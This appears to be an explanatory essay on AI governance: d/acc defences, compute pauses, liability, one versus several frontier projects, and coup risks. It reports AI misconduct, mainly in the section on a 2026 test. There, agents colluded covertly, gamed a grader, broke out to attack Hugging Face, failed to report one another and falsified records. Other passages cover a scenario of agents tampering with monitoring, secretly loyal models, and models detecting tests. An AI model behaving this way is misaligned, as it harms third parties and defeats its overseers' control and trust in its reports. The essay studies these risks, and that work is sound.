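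*Zero-knowledge proofs* are a cyber defence that lets people prove a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Anna wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green, are different colours. The friend hides them behind his back, either swaps them or leaves them, and shows them again. Anna says whether he swapped them, and they repeat this 20 times. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right every time would be about one in a million. Her correct answers therefore convince the friend, but he still does not know which ball is red.

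A computer can use the same principle to prove that a customer is over 18 without disclosing her name or date of birth. A shop that never receives these details cannot leak them, and any computer can check the proof. But somebody still has to issue the identity document, and many people may rely on the same proof software. In 2018 an engineer found a flaw in Zcash, a digital currency built on such proofs, that would have let an attacker create counterfeit coins undetected. The flaw had existed since the currency launched in 2016.

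*Community Notes* is Buterin's best-known example of information defence. Volunteers on the social network X write notes correcting misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. In simplified form, its software fits each rating to

rating = baseline + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

In a simple example, the baseline is 0.5 and two camps have viewpoints of +1 and −1. If the +1 camp rates a note 1 and the other camp rates it 0, the best fit is a helpfulness of 0 and a slant of 0.5. The fit is the same even if the +1 camp supplies 80 per cent of the ratings, so a large majority cannot get a partisan note approved. If both camps rate a note 0.9, its helpfulness is 0.4, the cut-off X has used.

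Slaughter and colleagues (2025) found that reposts fell by roughly 46 per cent after a note appeared on a post. Chuai and colleagues (2024) found no significant fall in overall engagement with misleading posts when X introduced the system, and suggested that notes often arrive too late. The two findings are compatible because a note can reduce reposts once it appears, even if most readers have already seen the post. Community Notes is less decentralised than the other examples. Outsiders can check the published code and ratings, but X can change the rules or close the service.

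### What happens when both sides invest more?

Buterin's programme depends on whether people can shift the offence-defence balance towards defence. One measure of this balance is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of spending on defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied how the balance changes as both sides invest more. In their models of ground invasions and software attacks, extra investment favours attackers at first, then favours defenders once both sides have invested enough. They called this *offensive-then-defensive scaling*.

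In a ground war, two small armies cannot cover a long border, so the attacker can look for a gap. If both armies are large enough to fill the border, the attacker has to break through prepared lines. Software is similar because a program contains a limited number of flaws, and defenders can remove the ones they find.

Suppose a program has *V* flaws, and attackers and defenders each find a share *s* of them independently. An attacker can break in by finding at least one flaw that the defenders missed. The chance of this is

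1 − (1 − *s*(1 − *s*))ⱽ

| Share of flaws each side finds | Attacker's chance with 10 flaws | Attacker's chance with 1,000 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 61% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 94% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 61% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 9.5% | almost 100% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 9.5% |

If software has 10 flaws, the attacker does best when each side finds half of them. If it has 1,000, the defenders must find nearly all of them before they are safe, so the dangerous period lasts much longer. In a speech in Mumbai on 3 November 2026, Buterin said that AI was undermining old assumptions, including the belief that software contains only a moderate number of undiscovered flaws, according to Faridi (2026) in *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin Argues AI Is Undermining Crypto Security Assumptions*.

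The many security repairs in late 2026 are what one would expect midway through this process. *The Silent Consensus*, an essay on OpenAI's website that gives its author's personal views, describes October's disclosures as part of an urgent effort to repair software before malicious people exploit it. The repairs show that defenders are finding many flaws, but not how many remain.

The model omits the need to repair flaws once they are found. Many owners were still running unsupported versions of PHP when attacks on it began. It also omits the new flaws that come with new software, which mean defenders have to keep investing. Attackers and defenders also may not search independently. If they use the same AI model, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps whichever side acts first. Giving defenders early access can therefore be useful even if attackers get the same AI model a few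 months later.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's result does not automatically apply to biology. Programmers can permanently fix a flaw in a program, but nobody can remove every weakness from the human immune system. More research may help attackers design many pathogens, while each new vaccine still needs testing and manufacture. Clean air is attractive partly because it does not require a separate remedy for each pathogen.

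### Making someone pay for AI's harm

The objection Buterin found most persuasive came from people who work on AI safety. They argued that filters, secure software and better institutions might take decades to build, while superintelligent AI might be only a few years away. In 2025 he responded with two proposals for slowing dangerous development, starting with legal liability.

If a person used an AI to cause harm, the victim could sue that person. Buterin likes user liability because the user decides what the AI does. Users who might have to pay damages would want tools that follow their instructions closely, which would give developers a reason to make such tools instead of independent agents. Many users could not afford to compensate the victims of a catastrophe, so he would also consider liability for developers and for companies that offer AI as a service.

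His most unusual suggestion is to hold the owners of hacked equipment partly responsible for the harm done with it. If an AI took over a company's computers and used them to cause a catastrophe, the company could be liable. This would give every hospital, laboratory and data centre a reason to improve its security, without an official having to tell each one how. But it could punish victims who had taken sensible precautions. A court could avoid this by holding owners liable only if they had been careless.

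Buterin prefers liability to rules based on a model's training cost, because such rules can quickly become outdated. California's SB 1047 bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. He noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek had since trained a leading model for about $6 million.

Liability becomes less effective as the possible harm grows. Suppose a company worth $1 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its expected payment is $1 million. Insurance would help only if the insurer could pay such a claim. Buterin acknowledges that lawsuits would do little to restrain armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

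### A global pause with three keys

If Buterin became convinced that liability was not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. He would use it at a critical moment, for example if near-superintelligent systems began acting in ways that risked catastrophe. He thinks a year of emergency work could achieve as much as a century of complacent work.

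Under one version of the plan, every industrial AI machine would contain a secure chip that kept it running only if it received new signatures each week from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military links. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the three bodies could not allow one country to continue while stopping another. Inspectors could check machines at random. Consumer devices would be exempt, and Buterin expects the nuisance of going online every week to discourage governments from including them.

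A global brake fits a decentralist programme better than it may appear, because the three bodies could only stop everyone, not choose anyone's research or give one country an advantage. Buterin contrasts this with proposals for the United States to win an AI race and then impose limits on China. He thinks those proposals could combine the dangers of a race with those of central control.

All three bodies must sign for the machines to run, so any one of them can stop the machines. This reverses the problem that worried Baruch in 1946, when a single veto could have protected a country that broke the rules. Requiring all three signatures also makes mistaken halts more likely. In the table, each body independently has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly withholding its signature at some point in a year, and a 70 per cent chance of withholding it in a real emergency. For simplicity, the calculation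 treats all refusals in the same year as happening together.

| The machines run if | Chance of a mistaken halt in a year | Chance of a halt in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| All three bodies sign | 5.9% | 97% |
| Any two sign | 0.1% | 78% |
| Any one signs | less than 0.001% | 34% |

Buterin's rule is best if missing an emergency would be much worse than stopping by mistake. But a body could also threaten to withhold its signature to win concessions from governments. And the three bodies would be less independent than the calculation assumes if the same few governments controlled all of them.

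The scheme also depends on the most advanced AI chips being made by only a few companies, so that inspectors can hope to cover every new machine. A flaw in the secure chip could disable the brake everywhere. Older machines would not have the chip, so the companies would need to install it years before anyone needed the brake.

A pause would also weaken with time. If better methods cut the computing power needed for the same work to a third each year, developers could make up for a 90 per cent cut in about 2.1 years and a 99 per cent cut in about 4.2 years. Having fewer machines would slow research into such methods, so this might take longer. Buterin calls both of his proposals temporary because he expects that within five years a laptop will be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do today.

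### Buterin's position in 2026

Buterin has become more willing to slow AI before an emergency. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to large data centre construction, Buterin at first preferred developing a pause button, according to Asianet Newsable's *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call To Pause AI Data*. On 8 November 2026 he wrote that slower growth in computing "seems quite net good", as Frances (2026) reports in *Crypto Bubble Check*.

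He gave three reasons. Better methods would soon let existing data centres do what larger ones could have done earlier, so the delay would be short. The world could use the time to improve its defences against cyberattacks and biological threats. Each year's delay in AI would set science back by less than a year, because other things also hold research back. The first reason weakens the second, because if methods improve quickly, defenders gain little extra time.

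Five days earlier, Dobler (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin warnt*, reported that Buterin considered a brake on AI hopeless. The two positions are consistent if he would welcome a slower expansion but thinks governments are unlikely to agree on a full stop. Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026) also quotes him as writing in February that he wanted to choose a direction for AI rather than embrace "undifferentiated acceleration".

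Buterin distinguishes between restricting what an AI can do and restricting who may use it. In October he praised the Chinese company Moonshot AI for leaving the most advanced offensive hacking skills out of the training data for its model Kimi 3.1, according to iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad*. He feared that the alternative was identity checks for everyone and worse access for people with the wrong nationality or credentials.

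His essay *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) criticises a plan that the writer Scott Alexander defends, in which safety-minded companies race ahead and use their lead to make AI safe. Buterin objects that people with opposite aims can use the same reasoning, because each side believes it is the good one. Using a term he takes from Alexander, he prefers "asymmetric" methods, which work better for people with good aims than for people with bad ones. According to EconoTimes, his alternatives include wider defensive capacity and splitting up the weights of AI models (*Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands*, 2026), along with cryptographic checks and international oversight (*Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company*, 2026).

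Some money has gone into these ideas. iProUP reports that Buterin has put $40 million into secure hardware, biodefence and cybersecurity. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him about his first essay, advertised a programme for people who wanted to start defensive technology companies. The investment firm Entrepreneur First offered them 12 weeks of living expenses in exchange for an option to invest $250,000 in each company. Buterin's own list of progress in 2024 included work on open-source vaccines and open-source medical imaging tools. These examples show that people are working on defence, but not whether attacks have become harder.

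### Must defence work everywhere?

Barnett and Scher (2025), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that defence would have to work in every relevant domain. A very capable AI could look for the weakest domain, so excellent computer security would not help much if the AI could release a pathogen instead. If defence has an independent 90 per cent chance of holding in each domain, the chance that it holds in all of them is 73 per cent for three domains and 35 per cent for ten.

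Buterin lists three ways an AI might take over (hacking computers, creating a plague and manipulating people) and names a defence against each. An AI would need only one of these to succeed, so overall protection depends on the weakest defence, even if partial adoption works well within one domain. Extra money should go to that defence, which may not be the one that attracts the most volunteers or investors.

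The best reply is that an attack may need several steps. An AI that wanted to release a plague might have to break into a laboratory's computers, get past DNA screening and persuade people to help. If each of these three steps has an independent 50 per cent chance of failing, the attack succeeds only 12.5 per cent of the time. But if the AI can try three separate attacks with the same independent chance of failing, and any one would be enough, at least one succeeds 87.5 per cent of the time. The argument depends on which description is more accurate, and it favours defenders less as robots let an AI do more without human help.

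Buterin can also reply that defences do not have to hold for ever if they give people time to use the pause button. Barnett and Scher favour building an international "off switch" for dangerous AI, so their practical proposals overlap with his. They want it to lead to a coordinated halt, whereas he would keep the capability in reserve for a critical period.

### Can a defensive technology stay defensive?

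Defences can make it safer to attack. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, partly because a country that could block retaliation might be more willing to strike first. Whether a defence threatens anyone therefore depends on what offensive weapons its owner has.

Buterin's case is strongest for technologies like air filters, which are hard to turn into weapons and do not protect an attacker from bombs. Software tools are easier to misuse, because a program that finds flaws is equally useful to people repairing them and people exploiting them. Leaving hacking skills out of a model's training only partly solves this problem if others can download the model and train it further. Limiting the programme to technologies like air filters would make it safer, but would exclude some of the most useful tools for repairing software.

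### Who holds builders to the criteria?

Anyone can call a project d/acc, and no authority can revoke the label. Buterin mentions people who use the name but describe their focus as "OFFENSE". Social approval may lead some builders to keep to the criteria, but profit and military contracts are competing incentives, and the approval may fade when the people who share the philosophy move on.

Buterin's main answer is to pay for the right projects. Open-source defences often have no obvious way to make money, so he has helped design methods for funding them without a central planner. In the latest, called *deep funding*, jurors judge which of two projects contributed more to a third. He chose narrow questions because people answer broad ones poorly. In one experiment, people offered about $80 whether it would save 2,000 birds or 200,000.

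Each juror answers only a small random sample of the questions. Competing AI models estimate the remaining answers, and the system combines the models to best match the jurors' judgements. This makes it harder for one person or one AI to control the money. But jurors may still be unable to tell whether a project will favour defence, since that may depend on how strangers use it years later.

Liability could fill part of this gap by making careless builders pay for the harm they cause, even if they never apply for funding. But courts can act only after the harm, and a builder with military customers may be exempt. A project that could cause a catastrophe on the first attempt would have to be examined before release by somebody with the power to block it, and neither the funding system nor the courts would give anyone that power.

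## One frontier AI project, several, or open models

Officials who wanted to examine dangerous AI models before release would need to know who was building them, which is easier if only a few organisations can. *Frontier* models, meaning the most capable at any time, could be developed in three main ways. A single national or international project could build them. A few competing laboratories could build them, keep the weights (the trained parameters) secret and sell access over the internet. Developers could also publish the weights for anyone to download and run. In late 2026 a handful of companies lead with closed models, and open-weight models follow some months behind.

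| | One project | A few laboratories | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Racing** | No rival at home, though a foreign rival may speed up | Each laboratory has a reason to hurry | Followers catch up cheaply, so leads are short |
| **Theft** | One well-guarded and very tempting target | Thieves can choose the weakest laboratory | Nothing to steal |
| **Power** | Most concentrated | Shared by a few companies | Most widely spread, though chips stay scarce |
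| **Misuse** | The project can cut off a user | Each laboratory can cut off a user | Nobody can cut off a user |
| **Recovery from error** | Quick, if the project notices the error | Rivals may notice, and customers can switch | Anyone can repair a copy, but nobody can recall them all |

### Would one project end the race?

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, examines whether the United States and its allies should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as a person. Forethought finds the answer very unclear, but its best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good.

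Merging western AI companies into one project would stop them from cutting safety to beat one another. But government rules might slow that race without a merger, and teams inside a single project can race too. Competition gives companies reasons to scrutinise one another's systems and publish safety research, and it may lead them to build safer products if customers can tell which ones are safer.

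Merging American AI projects could lengthen or shorten the US lead over China, depending on how China responds. Suppose American companies working separately would reach a dangerous level of AI in 36 months and Chinese companies in 42. The Americans could then pause for up to six months without losing their lead. If pooling their chips cut the American time to 30 months, they could pause for up to a year. But if China also merged its projects and needed only 33 months, the Americans could pause for only three months, half as long as without any merger.

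Forethought lists other ways a merger could backfire. A large project might be bureaucratic and produce fewer new ideas. China might try to slow it, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. If a government had justified the merger by the need to beat China, it might find it politically hard to pause, even with a long lead.

Forethought disputes the view that the rising cost of training will leave only one project anyway. It argues that higher costs lead to fewer projects, but not necessarily to one. If a frontier model costs $100 billion to train and the market is worth $250 billion, two developers can split the market and both profit, but three would lose money.

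### Sabotage as a brake

A single national project might also provoke an attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that any state's bid for sole control of superintelligence threatens its rivals, because the state could end up dominating them or could lose control of its AI and endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project, by methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. The paper calls this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and claims that it already describes the AI superpowers' position.

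A government gains by sabotaging a rival's AI project when it expects to lose more from the project than from retaliation. If it would lose 100 from the project's success and 10 from retaliation, it gains by sabotage once it thinks the project has more than a 10 per cent chance of succeeding. An openly national project that pooled a country's chips could raise that estimate.

This kind of deterrence looks less stable than the nuclear kind, because progress in AI is gradual and partly hidden, whereas a missile launch is a clear event. A rival might attack a harmless project or discover a dangerous one too late. It might also hesitate, as the United States did in the early 1960s when it considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Hendrycks and colleagues propose making deterrence more stable by giving rivals some view into data centres, building these far from cities and making clear in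 advance how each side would escalate.

If the main governments owned a project together, they would have less reason to sabotage it. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores this possibility. A joint project would need the trust that the Baruch Plan failed to create in 1946.

### One target for thieves, or several

If three laboratories each face a 10 per cent yearly risk that someone steals their weights, the chance of at least one theft is 27 per cent. A single project would have fewer systems to secure and could draw on a government's best defences. But Forethought expects it to attract more serious attacks, and earlier. If each serious attempt had a 5 per cent chance of success, six attempts a year would raise the yearly risk of theft to about 26 per cent.

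Forethought thinks merging frontier AI projects into one would probably do more to stop criminals and small states than to stop China, which has the skill to attack a well-guarded target and would then have a stronger motive to do so. A very large project could also be harder to secure, because some weaknesses grow with the number of employees and buildings.

Stealing a frontier model's weights is less useful when open-weight models are close behind. If the gap is four months, most thieves gain only a four-month advantage over anyone who waits for a comparable open model. Tight security is therefore most valuable when open models are also restricted.

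### How a few people could use AI to seize power

Even a dictator depends on soldiers and officials who may refuse an order. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that AI more capable than the best human experts could remove this dependence. A president could replace soldiers with machines that obey only the president. The head of an AI company could have its AI workers make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the head, and those models would pass this loyalty on until it reached military systems. A few insiders could also keep the best tools for hacking, weapons design and strategy for themselves.

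These dangers also exist with several companies, but Forethought considers them significantly greater with a single project. A single project has no competitors with the expertise and motive to expose a secret loyalty, and no commercial reason to sell its best models to outsiders. Its leaders would also work more closely with the government, so these two centres of power would be less independent of each other.

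Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers. Whether this helps depends on how much force a coup needs. Suppose each supplier's AI has an independent 5 per cent chance of carrying a secret loyalty.

| Suppliers of military robots | If a coup needs more than half the robots | If a third of the robots is enough |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 5% |
| Three, with a third each | 0.7% | 14% |

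Forethought itself notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces did not step in. Several suppliers are therefore safer than one only if the loyal forces are able and ready to resist. Otherwise the risk is a weakest-link problem, in which each additional supplier adds another way for a coup to start.

Wide access prevents a few insiders from monopolising the best tools, but it also gives those tools to other people who want to seize power. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, an essay about an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, predicts that comparable abilities will reach competitors and eventually open models. A smaller and less expert group could then disrupt important computer systems at a politically critical moment.

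Forethought's preference for several projects also depends on how likely it thinks an AI takeover is. It puts the chance of catastrophe from AIs with the wrong goals below 10 per cent. Suppose merging the projects would cut that risk by a fifth and raise the risk of permanent dictatorship by 3 percentage points. If the takeover risk starts at 10 per cent, the merger lowers it by only 2 points, which is less than the added risk of dictatorship. If it starts at 50 per cent, the merger lowers it by 10 points, so a more pessimistic reader could accept the rest of the analysis and still prefer a single project.

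Forethought cares more about getting a good version of either arrangement than about which one is chosen. A single project could be limited to basic training and safety tests, and required to share models close to its best with private companies that would adapt and sell them. Separate laboratories could be required to get permission from a central body before training a much more capable model. But while competing companies share their models because they need customers, a single project would do so because a rule required it, and its leaders could break the rule once they had enough power.

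### Are chips the new uranium?

States cannot easily deter terrorists by threatening their data centres, so Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep the most dangerous AI abilities away from terrorists. Governments would track advanced chips, for example with features that report a chip's location. AI companies would guard their models' weights and refuse malicious requests. The paper compares chips to uranium, because controlling uranium made it possible to restrict the spread of nuclear weapons.

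The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to spread through society slowly, as electricity did, and argue that limiting it to a few companies would create a monoculture, with thousands of products running on the same model. Training also keeps getting cheaper, so a government would need increasingly harsh measures to maintain the limits.

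Their follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), argues that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. The two sides may be describing different stages. Developers need vast numbers of chips to train a frontier model or run millions of copies. But once the weights are public, a criminal can download the model and may need only one copy.

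Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences outside the model. A model cannot determine from a request for a persuasive email whether the user is marketing a product or trying to steal passwords. An email filter has a better chance of catching the fraud, whether a person or a model wrote the message. For the same reason, they favour screening DNA orders over keeping knowledge of biology out of models. Their proposals overlap with d/acc, but they also stress ordinary government work such as early warning systems, legal protection for whistleblowers and compulsory accident reporting.

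They would also like several regulators, perhaps competing with each other, instead of one in charge of everything. This protects against a single regulator's blind spots, but it could also let a developer move to whichever regulator has the weakest requirements, unless all of them enforce a common minimum standard.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that spreading AI widely could make a superintelligence harder to control. But they regard catastrophe from an AI with the wrong goals as speculative, partly because organisations test a system on small tasks before trusting it with large ones. For example, a robot that broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips quickly would fail such a test, and its makers would redesign it. They advise governments to promote open models and competition cautiously, and to be ready to change course.

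### What a head start is worth

A developer can give trusted defenders first access to a model's strongest hacking abilities, which is a middle course between keeping the model secret and publishing it. Through Project Glasswing, for example, Anthropic gives selected organisations early access to its Mythos model so that they can repair their software. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that such restrictions may help in the short run. But they put the gap between frontier and publicly available models at a few months at most, so any head start is brief.

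The value of a few months' head start depends on how fast owners repair their systems. The table shows the share of known flaws that would remain unrepaired when attackers obtained a similar model.

| Defenders' head start | Owner repairs 30% of remaining flaws a month | Owner repairs 5% of remaining flaws a month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 34% | 86% |
| 6 months | 12% | 74% |
| 12 months | 1% | 54% |

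The faster owner may be like a large software company, and the slower one like a school or small hospital. Doubling the head start from three months to six helps the slower owner less than learning to repair flaws at the faster rate. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore want public money for testing and repairs at hospitals, schools, power grids and small government agencies, and rewards for people who report flaws in their systems.

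They add that for years free programs have found software flaws faster than any human, and that defenders ended up benefiting most. That encouraging record may not carry over to newer tools, because the older ones evidently missed the PHP flaws of October 2026, which had been in public code for many years.

Governments have done little of the work on resilience that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend. The two blame a policymaking system in which many people can block a decision, and warn that neglecting resilience makes drastic restrictions more tempting. Building it requires many agencies and organisations to act together, while a president can restrict a company with one order. If the restrictions then fail, for example because someone finds a much cheaper way to train models, an unprepared society will suffer more.

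### What would change Ramez Naam's mind

The technologist Ramez Naam makes a more political case for spreading AI. In *Plural AI*, a published interview, Naam (2026) calls concentrated power the greatest risk. He was born in Egypt under a dictatorship, and his father learned how much the government had lied only after moving to America. Naam compares AI to the printing press and quotes a 1501 decree in which Pope Alexander VI called for full control over the presses. Naam thinks the pope had good reason to fear for the Church's power, since Martin Luther later used printing to break its monopoly.

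The comparison with the printing press helps to explain why rulers may exaggerate the dangers of a technology that weakens them. It is less useful for understanding technologies that can act without a person. Unlike a press, which prints nothing until somebody sets the type, AI agents can work for days and start tasks that nobody gave them.

Naam thinks several closed laboratories are much safer than one, and that open models add further protection against monopoly. He expects customers to switch easily between models, because a language model doesn't tie its users together as an operating system or a social network does. He thinks attacks on software will get worse before defenders gain the advantage, but notes that many current attackers trick closed commercial models into helping them. Keeping a model closed therefore doesn't prevent its misuse, although the company can ban an attacker's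 account.

Naam says he would stop preferring plural AI if he really believed that a model by itself could pose "a material extinction risk". His disagreement with supporters of a single project is therefore largely about facts. But if developers keep publishing weights until such a model appears, the evidence that changes his mind may come too late, from a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. A developer could reduce this risk by running a new model on its own computers for some months before publishing it, though this would lengthen the gap between closed and open models.

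Naam wants developers to use one another's AIs to check their own. An attack four months before his interview showed what can happen when many AIs from one company interact.

### 1,200 agents and no alarm

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could break into software. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent was given a program with a known flaw and had to use the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Because of a mistake, some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some noticed traces of others in a shared store of software packages and began using the store to post messages to each other.

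Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden data without doing the tasks. But they wrongly expected the automatic grader to check how they had obtained it, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the grader.

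The agents organised themselves. One became a coordinator and issued roughly a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, and others delegated parts of their work. They adopted signals for vetoing or stopping an experiment. When one agent's run ended, others continued its projects. In her personal account, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra was struck that agents did not free-ride. Some risked failing their own tasks so that the rest could learn something, whereas self-interested people would often leave that to others. The group cheated using much of what the distributed view recommends, including overlapping functions and local initiative.

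The agents failed almost completely to act as a check on one another. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an unofficial explainer, reports that three agents considered warning people and that METR found no evidence that any of them tried. If 1,200 agents had each had an independent 1 per cent chance of raising the alarm, the chance that none would do so would have been about six in a million. Either each agent was far less likely than that to report the others, or their decisions were not independent.

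Both explanations are plausible for copies of similar models. Two copies of one model have identical weights, so they share the habits learned in training, and an argument that persuades one will usually persuade the other. In this case the agents also faced the same faulty test and read the same messages. Adding copies lets a group do more work but adds few new points of view. Some of the agents came from different OpenAI models, but that also gave little protection.

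This is strong evidence against relying on one developer's agents to police one another. It is weaker evidence against Naam's proposal, because no other company's AI was monitoring the agents. A separate organisation, Hugging Face, did help by disclosing the attack four days before 20 July, when OpenAI says it concluded that its agents had probably carried it out.

The attack is also relevant to the claim that organisations discover bad behaviour while the stakes are low. OpenAI's agents misbehaved in a test, and the company changed its procedures afterwards. But by then the agents had broken into another company's servers, so the test was less separate from the real world than OpenAI had assumed.

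### Do different companies' models make different mistakes?

A second company's model is a useful check only if it detects errors that the first one misses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 language models. On one set of test results, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time.

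Kim and colleagues found that models with the same developer or a similar design had more errors in common. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when both the developer and the design were different. The Decoder's *Language models tend to favor other LLMs that make mistakes* reports that a study of more than 130 models found the same trend. It also reports that a model judging other models' work tends to prefer those whose mistakes resemble its own.

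Suppose an AI makes a dangerous mistake in 5 per cent of cases and a reviewer misses 5 per cent of those mistakes. If their errors are independent, a mistake gets through in 0.25 per cent of cases. If the reviewer misses half of the mistakes because it shares the first AI's blind spots, a mistake gets through in at least 2.5 per cent of cases. The review still roughly halves the number of mistakes, but a company that assumed independence would underestimate the remaining risk about tenfold.

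These studies cover test questions and job applications, not agents tempted to cheat. Two models could misread the same question and still differ in how willing they are to report a crime. But nobody can assume that they will differ, and the only way to find out is to test different companies' models in situations like the one in July. Software that blocks an agent's connections regardless of what the agent argues would add a different kind of check.

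### Recovering from a loss of control

Recovery starts with an accurate account of what happened. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI, which was too little time to read the records by hand. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). They did not notice the model lying, but were not confident that they would have detected it. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the records, though on a small scale. A model from a different company would have had less in common with the models under investigation, but it would have needed access to OpenAI's confidential data.

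METR now wants AI companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. Investigators would be able to run the models involved and study their training data. Without such access, a company can block the route its agents used without fixing what led them to look for one.

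OpenAI's remedies concentrate on containment. It promised tighter limits on internet access, better separation between agents and more monitoring of their written reasoning. Staff will pause some activity if they cannot quickly explain a security alert, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*. A company that runs its own models can do this because it can switch off every copy, but nobody could do the same for an open-weight model that misbehaved on thousands of private computers.

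Cotra fears that a future group of agents could hide inside an AI company, tamper with its monitoring and recruit each new model the company builds. She thinks agents may be able to set up such a hidden operation within six months of the attack's investigation. Her forecast assumes another leap as large as the one that surprised her. But her scenario shows why a pause button may not be enough, since the company could only switch off agents it knew were running.

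Pre-release tests have become less reassuring. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, found that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing serious risks, but most such efforts are voluntary. Ashwini Vaishnaw, an Indian government minister, writes in a foreword that the world's frameworks for managing AI risks are immature, with few quantitative benchmarks and significant gaps in the evidence. Societies are therefore being asked to rely on little-tested recovery measures.

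### Pacing and the White House accord

AI companies might keep the benefits of competition and avoid a reckless race if they agreed on how fast to go. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for this in a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and then seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

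Evaluators inside a company can see more than inspectors who visit occasionally, so cheating is harder to hide from them. But they cannot slow any company down by themselves. A laboratory that paused alone would lose ground to the rest, so the first promise was the least burdensome one, to let evaluators in.

On 29 September President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It may improve the detection of violations, but it doesn't include a fine, and both detection and a fine were necessary in the earlier game between two developers. A company could still lose customers or investors if the auditor published a bad audit.

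Both initiatives depend on a small number of leading companies, and open-weight developers elsewhere could continue if those companies slowed down. If the leaders had a four-month advantage and paused for six months while the others kept up their pace, open models would pass them before the pause ended. The others might slow down too, because they learn partly from the leaders' products. Pacing is therefore most likely to work for short periods, or under an agreement that includes the main open-weight developers and their governments.
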